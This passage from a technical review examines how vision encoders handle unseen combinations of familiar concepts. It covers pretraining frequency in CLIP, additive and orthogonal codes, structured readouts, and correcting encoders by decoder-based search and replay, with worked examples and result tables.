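An accuracy of 0.002% means less than one correct answer on the test set of 32,000 pictures. Guessing two animals and a background at random would be right about once in 5,000 pictures, or 0.02%, so the supervised encoders did worse than chance. But the strict scoring exaggerates the failure, because an encoder that named both animals correctly and always chose a familiar background for them would also score zero.

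The splits also differ in how much data they leave for training, which may explain part of the gap between backgrounds and textures. This difference cannot explain the success on new pairs of animals, because that split had less training data than the texture split. Brady and colleagues attribute this success to the lack of overlap.

They then replaced the first stage with pretrained Transformers and allowed some fine-tuning. Like DINO, I-JEPA had learned from ImageNet without labels, but by predicting the features of hidden regions instead of comparing altered views of a picture. DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP2 had learned from much larger collections, with CLIP and SigLIP2 using captioned pictures. On new backgrounds, even the ImageNet models did better than models trained from scratch, and the models with more pretraining data did better still. Training with labels also helped. The trend on new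 textures was similar but weaker.

Brady and colleagues conclude that large amounts of data can make up for missing structure in an encoder. Their figures are somewhat optimistic because they report the best combination of second stage and fine-tuning for each pretrained model. The models also differ in ways other than their data, so the trend does not isolate the effect of scale.

The gain is also hard to interpret. A penguin in a desert is new to the encoder's second stage, but the pretrained stage may have been trained on similar images from the web. If so, the encoder's success is little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar combinations.

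### How familiar a combination was to CLIP

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) searches the pretraining data to build test sets of photographs showing several objects that each occur in that data but never together. CLIP's performance on these photographs followed a consistent trend across architectures, model sizes and amounts of pretraining data, and the frequency of the objects in that data predicted it. This is probably the strongest evidence that scale helps on real images, because the search rules out the most obvious form of familiarity, which is having seen the objects together.

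It also suggests that CLIP needs to have seen the individual objects often. A larger dataset helps because it contains more pictures of each object, but rare objects remain rare relative to common ones however large the dataset is. Networks in the artificial tasks likewise recombined common modules better than rare ones.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) finds that the frequency of the pair matters too. It measures this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

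PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

Suppose "dog" and "sofa" each occur in 1% of captions. If they were independent, they would occur together in one caption in 10,000. If they actually occur together in one in 1,000, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 10 and the PMI is positive. At one in 100,000, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is negative. Dividing by the separate frequencies keeps a pair of common words from scoring highly merely because both are common.

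The paper tested CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, 400 million captioned web images, on synthetic pictures of many pairs of concepts. It measured how much more often each pair occurs together in the captions than chance would predict, using pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI correlated with accuracy at 0.97, and accuracy differed by 14% between pictures in the top and bottom 5% of PMI values. So CLIP does worse on a common object when it is shown with something it rarely appears with in the captions.

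A gap of 14% is much smaller than the collapse of encoders trained from scratch on PUG. But the two tests are not equivalent, because a pair with low PMI may still occur many times among 400 million captions. Captions also mention only some of what a picture shows, so both papers' counts only approximate how often visual combinations occur.

### More images or more combinations?

Larger web datasets usually contain both more pictures of familiar combinations and more kinds of combination, so studies of web models cannot easily show which helps. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separate the two effects by training networks from scratch on synthetic pictures. They point out that even LAION-400M lacks many plausible pairs of adjective and noun, such as "melted apple".

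In their design, each of two concepts, such as colour and shape, has *n* values, and each value occurs in training with *k* values of the other concept. Training therefore covers *nk* of the *n*² combinations. The grid of moons, hearts and stars has *n* = 3 and *k* = 2. Other properties, such as position, vary freely and are unlabelled. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, learns to predict both concepts. To favour the networks, the team stopped training at the point where accuracy on the unseen combinations was highest.

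With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the networks were nearly perfect on seen combinations, but accuracy on unseen ones fell by 27% to 95%. The fall was uneven, as in the earlier studies of disentangled codes. Recognition of coloured digits dropped by about 78%, but in every dataset at least one concept lost little accuracy. For example, orientation in one set of sprites lost 3%.

To test the effect of quantity, the team kept the combinations fixed and increased the number of pictures fourfold, from 7,500 to 30,000 on two datasets and to as many as 120,000 on two others. The networks still lost 60% to 80% of their accuracy on unseen combinations. However, this was a severe test because it used *k* = 1. If red pictures always show moons and yellow pictures always show hearts, a network can get both labels right from colour alone, and adding more red moons won't correct that. With *k* = 2, that shortcut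 would fail on some training pictures, so quantity might help more.

The team tested diversity in two ways:

- It raised *n* while keeping the size of the dataset fixed and leaving out one combination per value, so that *k* = *n* − 1.
- It kept *n* at its largest value and raised *k*.

Accuracy on unseen combinations improved both times. But raising *n* also raises the share of combinations seen, from two thirds at *n* = 3 to nine tenths at *n* = 10, so it does not isolate the effect of the number of values. Raising *k* alone gives clearer evidence that coverage matters.

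The team then examined how the codes change as coverage grows. They trained a new linear readout on all the combinations, including those left out before, to see whether the features contained the information at all. They also modelled each code as the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its shape, and measured how much of the variation in the codes this explained.

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a readout trained on all combinations | Accuracy of the original network on unseen ones | Structure of the code |
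|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Mixed |
| 25% to 75% | 100% | 60% to 80% | Sums begin to fit |
| Above 75% | 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | Sums fit well (R² above 0.8) |

In the middle range, the network encodes the information but puts some new combinations in the wrong place, like the encoders that Montero and colleagues plotted. A readout can learn where those combinations are if it is trained on every combination, but not if it is trained only on the familiar ones.

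If networks always needed to train on three quarters of the combinations, coverage would not be a practical remedy. Two concepts with ten values each would require 75 combinations, but ten such concepts would require 7.5 billion. The requirement may be less severe, because in the artificial tasks that Redhardt and colleagues studied, the share of tasks needed shrank as the family of tasks grew. This does not contradict the results of Uselis and colleagues, who varied only two labelled concepts at a time, but nobody has shown that the share also shrinks for images.

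### When two combinations per value are enough

The reason for wanting codes that add up is that they need very little coverage. If the code of every picture is a vector for its colour plus a vector for its shape, then

code(yellow heart) = code(red heart) + code(yellow moon) − code(red moon)

The sum works here because the encoder determines how the codes combine. With pixels, the image format determines this, and the same sum drew a green moon on top of a red heart. Uselis and colleagues proved that, with codes like these, *k* = 2 is enough for a linear classifier to label every unseen combination correctly, assuming that the colour and shape vectors are as independent of each other as possible, so that together they span 2*n* − 1 dimensions.

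The training combinations also have to link all the values together. If red and yellow occur only with moons and hearts, and blue and green only with stars and squares, each value has two partners, but the eight codes span only six of the seven dimensions. No training picture constrains the classifier along the missing dimension, and the code for a red star lies partly along it. The networks in the artificial tasks failed when the values were separated into groups like this. Choosing combinations that form a single chain, with each colour sharing a shape with the next, avoids the separation.

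The team used this result to test pretrained models, including a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, DINOv2 and CLIP. They estimated a vector for each value of a concept, such as a particular colour or shape, from two combinations containing that value, then used these vectors to label the remaining combinations. If the codes added up exactly, every label would be right. In every dataset, the best model labelled at least one concept with over 90% accuracy, and all of the models did so for the backgrounds in PUG. CLIP was best at colour and DINOv2 was best at shape, scale and orientation, but no model labelled everything correctly.

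When the team instead trained small classifiers on the frozen features, all the pretrained models beat a network trained from scratch. Their accuracy on new combinations still rose with the number of combinations the classifier had seen. Pretraining therefore reduces how many combinations the training data for a later task must cover, but some coverage is still needed.

### Does stable transfer require codes that add up?

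In a 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues reverse the question, and ask what an encoder must be like if it does generalise. They keep the encoder fixed and train linear readouts on small subsets of the combinations. This covers ordinary readouts of a frozen encoder, and also CLIP, whose text encoder supplies the readout's weights from phrases such as "a photo of a cat". They set three requirements:

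- Divisibility: the space of codes has room for every combination, so that each one has a region where the readout gives the right labels.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted subset labels every combination correctly, including the ones it never saw.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every picture.

Their main theorem covers concepts with two values each. For *m* such concepts, the permitted subsets are either all sets of 2^(*m*−1) + 1 combinations (just over half of the total) or sets of 1 + *m* combinations, each containing one starting combination and every combination that differs from it in exactly one concept. Under these requirements, each picture's code must be a sum of one vector per concept, and changes in different concepts must move the code in perpendicular directions.

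With two shapes and two colours, both rules allow any three of the four pictures. The proof then runs roughly as follows.

1. On data that a linear boundary can separate, gradient descent with the standard loss approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Those nearest examples determine where the boundary lies.
2. Stability requires the same boundary whichever three pictures are in training. This is possible only if every training picture is one of the nearest examples, so all moons are equally far from the shape boundary, whatever their colour.
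3. Changing the colour therefore does not change the shape score. The weights of the shape readout point along the line from moon to heart, so the shift for colour must be perpendicular to the shift for shape.
4. Changing moon to heart adds the same shift to a red picture and to a yellow one, which means that the codes add up.

A small example shows what each requirement contributes. Suppose the red moon's code is (0, 0), the red heart's is (1, 0) and the yellow moon's is (0, 1). If the effects of shape and color add, the yellow heart's code is (1, 1), and any three of the four pictures give a shape boundary at 0.5 on the first axis.

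If the yellow heart is moved to (0.6, 1), a readout trained on the other three pictures still puts the boundary at 0.5 and classifies the yellow heart correctly. A readout trained on the red moon, the yellow moon and the yellow heart puts the boundary at 0.3 and classifies the red heart correctly. Whichever three pictures are used for training, the readouts give the right shape and colour for the fourth. The encoder meets the transferability requirement although its codes are not additive. It fails only the stability requirement, because the boundary moves between training sets, which changes the probabilities.

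The exact sum follows from requiring identical probabilities, not just correct answers. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an ideal that may hold only approximately in practice. The paper's title claim that compositional generalisation "requires" linear, orthogonal representations is true under their definition of such generalisation, which includes stability. These representations are also sufficient in the two-valued case.

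With an encoder of this kind, 100 vectors are enough to specify the codes for all ten billion combinations of ten concepts with ten values each. The code needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, however many values each one has.

### How closely pretrained models fit

The team measured how far encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families are from this ideal on PUG, dSprites and MPI3D. They estimated the vector for each value by averaging the codes of all pictures that share it, then checked how well sums of these vectors reproduced the individual codes. Before this check, they discarded the parts of the code that the readouts do not use and rescaled the rest, so that a few dominant directions would not inflate the score.

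The sums explained between 0.4 and 0.6 of the variation. A random baseline scored between 0.12 and 0.42, though the pretrained models scored higher than it on each dataset. The baseline's scores are high enough to show that a fair part of the pretrained models' scores does not come from anything they learned.

The directions for different concepts were close to perpendicular. Their average similarity was 0.09 to 0.12, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network. Directions within the same concept had a similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55.

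The team then trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations not used in training. On all three datasets, models whose codes were closer to sums were more accurate on the new combinations. The relationship held when the share of combinations used in training varied from 0.1% to 99.9%.

Redhardt and colleagues found a similar relationship in four text-to-image models. They gave the models prompts such as one for a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt, and tried to recover the requested parts from the models' internal activity with a linear readout. The models succeeded more often on the types of prompt whose parts the readout could recover. The readout's success explained between 49% and 76% of the variation in the models' success, depending on the model.

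These are correlations, and better training could improve both the structure of the code and the accuracy. Three gaps also separate the theorem from the measurements:

- The theorem covers concepts with two values, while most of the concepts in the test had more. The team used the natural extension of the condition.
- The theorem fixes the encoder and retrains the readout on many subsets. Real encoders learn once, from a single dataset, and the theorem does not say which training produces the required codes.
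- The requirement is a worst case over all permitted subsets, whereas in practice a model may only need to work for typical ones.

The experiments with networks trained from scratch partly address the second gap, since codes that add up emerged there as coverage grew. In further synthetic tests, Uselis and colleagues found that this effect grew stronger with the number of concepts. If that holds for photographs, which vary in many ways at once, it would favour large web datasets over the small grids used in most experiments.

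### Giving the readout the structure

If a frozen encoder already contains the right information, a better readout might be enough to recombine it. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Support×Operation Factorization* with frozen DINOv3 and SigLIP2 features. The task was to identify what changed between two versions of a picture, and where.

In an extended version of 3D Shapes, the change shifts the hue, inverts the colours or adds stripes on the floor, the wall or the object, which gives nine combinations. The readout trains on eight and must recognise the ninth. A second dataset applies the same edits to people, vehicles and backgrounds in photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. A third uses pictures rendered with the physics simulator MuJoCo.

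The readout receives the difference between the features of the two pictures. It computes a score for each combination of place *s* and kind of change *o* as

*E*(*s*, *o*) = *A*(*s*) × π(*s*, *o*)

Here *A* is the amount of change in that place and π is the probability of each kind of change, given the features there. Place and kind therefore enter separately, and a new combination needs no parameters of its own. One version of the readout received each training combination's position in the three-by-three grid. The other received only an arbitrary label for each combination and had to learn the arrangement. The table shows the accuracy of each DINOv3 readout on held-out cases, where chance is 0.11.

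| Readout | 3D Shapes | COCO | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, grid given | 0.874 | 0.799 | 0.452 |
| Structured, grid learned | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.569 |
| Attention network | 0.160 | 0.117 | 0.024 |
| Small neural network | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.004 |

The ordinary readouts scored around chance or below, although they had separate labels for place and kind of change. A frozen encoder can therefore seem to fail on new combinations when much of the failure lies in the readout. The readout also contributes to the successes. On COCO, the structured readout with the grid given scored 0.573 on the features of an untrained network and 0.503 on raw pixels, so the structure accounts for a good deal of the result and pretraining for the rest.

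Changing the encoder to SigLIP2 did not fix the failure on MuJoCo, where it scored 0.476 and 0.484. The readouts recognised new cases of stripes almost perfectly but mostly failed on hue and inversion. The researchers pasted the stripes onto the finished image, but made the other two changes by altering the object's material and rendering the scene again. They suggest that material changes leave a less distinctive trace in the features, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

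The scoring rule also makes a large difference on MuJoCo. If the scorer matches each kind of change to its best output separately, a readout that sends hue changes and inversions to the same output gets credit for both. The readout that learned the grid would score 0.790 under that rule, but it scores 0.569 when each kind of change must have a different output. Mahon and colleagues found the same flaw in disentanglement scores that match two factors to one part of the code.

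Another way to add structure after the encoder is to group its features into slots, one per object. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compares the ordinary patch features of DINOv2 and SigLIP2 with object-centric versions grouped this way. A second network uses the features to answer questions about pictures that combine familiar properties in new ways, taken from three sets of synthetic scenes.

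The object-centric versions did better on the harder splits. They also generally did better when the training data were scarce or uniform, or when the second network had to be small. The ordinary features matched, and sometimes beat, them on the easier splits, but usually only with large, varied training data and a bigger second network. When models start from the same kind of pretrained features, more data and computation can therefore make up for less structure, but this worked less well as the new combinations became harder.

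## Can a wrong code be corrected by inverting a decoder?

*Transferability of Compositionality* (2020) treats the code an encoder produces in a single pass as a first guess and corrects it for each input. Li and colleagues argue there that the ability to extract a disentangled code does not transfer naturally to test data, because the extraction network performs worse when the input distribution changes. They therefore add an auxiliary network that reconstructs the input from the code. At test time they adjust the code, keeping the network's weights fixed, so that the reconstruction fits the input better. In various experiments, accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher than the baselines'.

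Li's 2021 paper describes a version with three networks that train together. An encoder produces the code, one decoder turns the code into the task's output, and a second decoder turns it back into the input. For a test input, the encoder produces an initial code, a search using the second decoder improves it, and the first decoder produces the output from the improved code. This turns encoding into a decoding problem, so structure that is easy to build into a decoder also helps with encoding the input.

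### A search on the three-pixel image

The gated lamp encoder maps the image of two lit lamps, (1, 2, 1), to (0, 1), its code for lamp 2 alone. The additive decoder outputs *z*₁(1, 1, 0) + *z*₂(0, 1, 1), so it decodes this code to the image (0, 1, 1). The left and middle pixels are each too dark by 1, so the squared error is 2.

The gradient of the error with respect to each lamp is twice the sum of the errors at the pixels it lights, which is 2 × (−1 − 1) = −4 for lamp 1 and 2 × (−1 + 0) = −2 for lamp 2. A gradient step of size 0.25 subtracts 0.25 times these numbers from the code, moving it from (0, 1) to (1, 1.5).

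| Step | Code | Image the decoder draws | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | (1, 1.5) | (1, 2.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1) | (0.75, 1.75, 1) | 0.125 |
| 3 | (1, 1.125) | (1, 2.125, 1.125) | 0.031 |

The first step makes the estimate for lamp 2 worse, because the middle pixel needs more light and either lamp could supply it. Later steps undo this. Each step cuts the error to a quarter of its previous value, and the code approaches (1, 1), the only code with zero error. The encoder's false rule affects only where the search starts.

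### Starting points and familiar values

In the lamp example, every starting code leads to the right answer, but with pictures of objects the search can get stuck. Suppose a decoder draws a white ball, 10 pixels wide, on a black row of pixels, and the code is the ball's position. If the search's guess is 30 pixels from the true position, 20 pixels are wrong, and moving the guess by one pixel in either direction still leaves 20 wrong. The gradient is zero, so the search never moves. If the guess is 4 pixels away, only 8 pixels are wrong, and each pixel of movement towards the ball corrects two of them.

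The encoder's guess therefore matters even when it is wrong. Brady and colleagues also start their search from it, and note that a distant start can make the search slow or leave it at a poor solution. The encoders that Montero and colleagues tested usually got the position or colour of a new combination right and the shape wrong. Such a guess is a good starting point for position but may be a worse one for shape, since a code halfway between a square and a heart can decode to an image that matches the input worse than either shape would.

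The search can also reach codes that the decoder never received in training, for which its pictures are meaningless. Li suggests storing some training samples and keeping each part of the test code close to the stored values of the same part. Because the constraint applies to each part separately, it allows new combinations. For a yellow heart, the colour part has to stay near some stored colour and the shape part near some stored shape, but the two can come from different samples.

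Brady and colleagues get a similar effect without storing samples. They add a penalty on the entropy of the readout's output, which is low when the readout gives most of its probability to one animal or background. The penalty assumes that a readout is confident about slots like those it was trained on. But a readout can also be confident and wrong, so the penalty may hold a slot at the wrong animal. Their search also uses labels indirectly, because the readout was trained on labelled familiar pictures.

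Li conjectures, without testing it in the paper, that people do something similar. A driver can chat on a familiar road but needs time and attention on an unfamiliar one, perhaps because a poor first guess needs more optimisation. Long-term memory would serve as the stored samples.

### Training the encoder on its decoder's pictures

Search corrects one code at a time, whereas replay corrects the encoder by training it on pictures the decoder makes from recombined codes. The name "replay" matches a proposal in neuroscience that the hippocampus derives new knowledge by recombining what it has already learned.

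In the lamp example, replay combines "on" for lamp 1 from one training code with "on" for lamp 2 from another, and the decoder generates an image from the resulting code, (1, 1). This produces the held-out image, (1, 2, 1), paired with its correct code. For lamp 1, every encoder of the form *x*₁(1 − *cx*₃) fits the three training images and outputs 1 − *c* for this one. The squared error against the correct value is *c*², so training now favours *c* = 0, the plain encoder.

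Wiedemer and colleagues wrote this as a compositional consistency loss,

E ‖ *g*(*f*(*z*′)) − *z*′ ‖²

where *g* is the encoder, *f* the decoder and *z*′ a recombined code. To make *z*′, they encode two training images from the same batch and pick each slot at random from one or the other. Every slot value is then familiar, while the combination may be new. The encoder can return the slots in a different order, so an algorithm matches them up before computing the loss.

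Their theorem states when this is enough. An autoencoder recovers the true slots for every combination, up to order and units, if:

- the true generator is smooth and invertible, each pixel depends on at most one slot at a time, and no object splits into independent pieces
- every value of every slot occurs in training, and the training combinations form a convex set, meaning that all the points on a straight line between two training combinations are also in the set
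- the decoder is additive, and draws each pixel of the training images from at most one slot
- the reconstruction loss and the consistency loss are both exactly zero

These conditions are narrow. The lamps don't meet them, because both lamps light the middle sensor and three separate images do not form a convex set. Replay worked for the lamps only because their states were given, which made the decoder's output for the new combination certain. The moons and hearts do not form a convex set either, because shape takes separate values with nothing in between.

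The experiments used the pictures of two non-overlapping shapes described earlier. The team first trained an additive autoencoder on reconstruction alone for 100 passes through the data, then added the consistency loss for another 200. The codes for new combinations were best when both losses were lowest, as the theorem predicts.

They then changed a standard object-centric model, Slot Attention, one piece at a time. Its decoder is non-additive because its masks compete for each pixel, so they replaced these with masks computed separately for each slot. Slot Attention also starts every pass from random slot values, so the same picture can get slightly different codes, which makes it hard to train the encoder to match a target. The last change therefore gave the slots fixed starting values. The table shows R² on new combinations. On familiar ones, every version scored 0.99 on both measures.

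| Version of Slot Attention | True slots predicted from the code | Redrawn image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss, fixed start | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Making the decoder additive changed almost nothing on its own, and the 0.02 difference in the codes is smaller than the spread between runs. Yet when the decoders were tested separately, the additive one drew new combinations correctly and the standard one did not. The encoder was therefore limiting the model. The consistency loss improved the codes most, while the fixed start mattered most for the redrawn images. Because the table adds the changes cumulatively, it does not show what the consistency loss would do with the standard decoder, which would have given the encoder badly drawn pictures.

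### Search and replay on rendered animals

Brady and colleagues applied both methods to PUG, the renderings of animals in different settings. They started with the VAEs they had trained without labels, whose Transformer decoder is penalized when a pixel attends to several slots. For replay, they froze the decoder and trained the encoder for 15,000 steps on shuffled slots.

On pictures with new pairings of animal and background, an encoder trained from scratch identified everything correctly in 7.9% of cases before replay and 83.4% after. Replay also raised accuracy for every pretrained encoder tested, and search after replay raised it further.

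Replay produces an ordinary encoder that processes a picture in one pass. The low scores before replay therefore arose because the training pictures did not determine the right codes, not because the architecture was unable to represent them. The decoder supplied the missing examples.

Replay could not be used for new textures because each slot describes a whole animal or a whole background. A grey elephant's slot contains both "elephant" and "grey", so shuffling whole slots can put the elephant in a new place but cannot turn it blue. Search can change any number within a slot, and it improved accuracy on new textures for every model.

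The theory explains that improvement less easily than it explains the success on backgrounds. If an animal and its texture share a slot, a blue elephant is a new value of that slot, and the guarantees for decoders cover only values seen in training. The decoder must have learned something about recombining textures with animals, even though neither its slot structure nor the penalty made this necessary.

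Two further tests, both on the new backgrounds, examined how much structure the decoder needs. A Transformer decoder that had no attention penalty and also let image patches exchange information reached 78.5% after replay, compared with 83.4% for the penalised decoder. A convolutional autoencoder with one undivided code matched the slot-based model before search, but improved far less over 750 steps of search. These results suggest that dividing the code into slots matters more than keeping interactions between slots small, though the two tests used different procedures and networks.

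The flexible decoder did nearly as well despite falling outside the theorem's guaranteed class. This means the remedy doesn't depend on meeting the theorem's conditions exactly, which nobody can do at scale, but also that the theorem explains less of the result. Brady and colleagues attribute the flexible decoder's success to implicit preferences in training. Such preferences might in principle help an encoder too, but on this dataset they helped only the decoders.

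### The cost in time

Brady and colleagues call both methods efficient in the abstract on the paper's ICML page. The timings in the appendix support this for replay but not yet for search.

| Procedure | Time per step | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the VAE | 366 ms | 300,000 | About 30 hours |
| Replay | 170 ms | 15,000 | About 43 minutes |
| Search, for each batch of 32 pictures | 215 ms | 300 to 750 | About 1 to 3 minutes |

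Replay adds about 2% to the training time and takes no extra time afterwards. Search takes two to five seconds per picture, or between 18 and 45 hours for the 32,000 test pictures with new backgrounds. A system could reserve search for pictures that the decoder reproduces badly from the encoder's first guess, in the spirit of Li's conjecture about unfamiliar roads. A car or a robot still could not wait several seconds for each frame.

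Training the decoder is slow too. An encoder trained with labels took about 55 ms per training step, less than a sixth of the time a VAE took. Brady and colleagues suggest decoding only some of the pixels at each step, but leave this for future work.

Vision as inverse graphics is the idea of perceiving a scene by working out how to draw it. Inference was slow in inverse graphics long before researchers worried about new combinations. *Attend, Infer, Repeat* (2016) describes inference in such models as "hard and slow", partly because it relied on lengthy random sampling, and proposes a trained encoder that does it in one pass. Encoders were thus a way to avoid search, and when they fail on new combinations, some of that search is needed again. Williams (2023), in *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding*, argues for reconstructing whole 3D scenes, including each object's shape,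 appearance and pose, the lighting and the camera. He still calls inference perhaps the most challenging problem for this approach.

### Implausible recombinations

Shuffling slots can also produce pictures that make no sense. For example, one picture's background might be in slot 1 and another's in slot 3. If replay picks each slot at random from the two pictures, a quarter of the mixtures have two backgrounds and another quarter have none. The problem disappears if the encoder always puts the background in the same slot, but the usual training objectives do not require that.

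Wiedemer and colleagues mention two backgrounds as an example of what uniform shuffling might produce in more complex scenes, and call for a better way of sampling. That would require telling plausible combinations from implausible ones. A filter that learned to do this from the training data might reject the penguin in the desert, the kind of picture replay is meant to supply. It may be better to keep some implausible pictures, since one with two backgrounds mainly wastes training time, as long as the encoder can still recover the code from it.

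### When the decoder is wrong as well

Search and replay both assume that the decoder draws new combinations correctly, so neither could have repaired the networks in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, which drew several bumps even when given perfect codes.

A flawed decoder for the lamps shows what happens instead. Let it draw

*z*₁(1 − *z*₂)(1, 1, 0) + *z*₂(0, 1, 1)

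This decoder fits all three training images, but for two lit lamps it draws (0, 1, 1), which is lamp 2 alone. An unrestricted search for the code of the true image, (1, 2, 1), leads to absurd codes. The code (10, 0.9), with lamp 1 at ten times its full brightness, has an error of only 0.02, and more extreme codes get even closer to zero. The correct code, (1, 1), has an error of 2.

If the search must keep each lamp's value between 0 and 1, the best code is (1, 0.5), with an error of 1.5. This code is wrong, but the large remaining error is a warning. Keeping the parts near familiar values therefore also makes a bad decoder easier to detect.

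Replay with this decoder does more harm. The decoder draws the same picture for (0, 1) and (1, 1), so replay trains the encoder to output two different codes for one image. If both codes occur equally often, the best compromise is (0.5, 1). The encoder used to encode an image of lamp 2 alone correctly, but now encodes it with lamp 1 half on.

Even when a decoder has the right form, its learned weights can also be wrong. This was true of the sparse autoencoders that Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied, where optimising the code for each input did not help.

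A change of domain causes a similar but milder problem. In the earlier daylight example, the image of lamp 1 alone is (1.3, 1.3, 0.3), and the plain encoder returns (1.3, 0.3). Search with the additive decoder from the dark room returns (1.2, 0.2), which is slightly closer but still wrong, because the decoder cannot reproduce daylight with any setting of the lamps. The remaining reconstruction error is only 0.03, so it gives little warning that the code is wrong. Replay does not help, because its images all come from the same dark room.

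### Inverting larger generators

Diffusion models used as classifiers are related to search and replay, but they are much larger. They classify a picture by measuring how well the model accounts for it given each candidate label, then picking the best label. Brady and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wang and colleagues and by Jeong and colleagues as examples of a generative approach helping with new combinations. Classifying this way compares a list of candidates instead of taking gradient steps, so it cannot get stuck at a bad starting point. But the list grows quickly. PUG's 32 animals and ten settings give 4,960 ways to put two different animals in one setting, and each needs its own pass through the generator.

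Brady and colleagues also cite two 2023 papers by Prabhudesai and colleagues, in which methods similar to search improved the separation of objects in unfamiliar images and made classifiers more robust. Others trained encoders on images from a generator, a method similar to replay, and reported better representations. These results support the general approach, but they do not isolate new combinations of familiar parts as cleanly as PUG does.

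*Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024) extends inversion from images to behaviour. It keeps a pretrained generator fixed and searches for the concept under which the generator best reproduces a few demonstrations of a new task. A slow search is easier to justify here than for every frame of a video, because one search covers several demonstrations and the generator can reuse the resulting concept.

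How well this works at scale depends on how well large generators draw new combinations. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) tests this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with eight combinations of attributes. The models had to generate a combination that differed in two attributes from every combination in training. For each of 100 generated faces, the paper uses DINOv2 features to find the most similar real photograph and checks whether that photograph has the requested combination.

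| Model | Nearest photograph matches | Five nearest photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DiT, a diffusion model | 27% | 36% |
| MaskGIT, which predicts discrete image tokens | 21% | 16% |
| MaskGIT with an added continuous objective | 31% | 27% |

The generators scored above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight equally common combinations, but most of their faces looked most like photographs with a different combination from the one requested. The measure is rough because faces can also resemble each other in pose or lighting. If the scores are even approximately right, replay with these generators would often pair the requested code with an image that doesn't match it.
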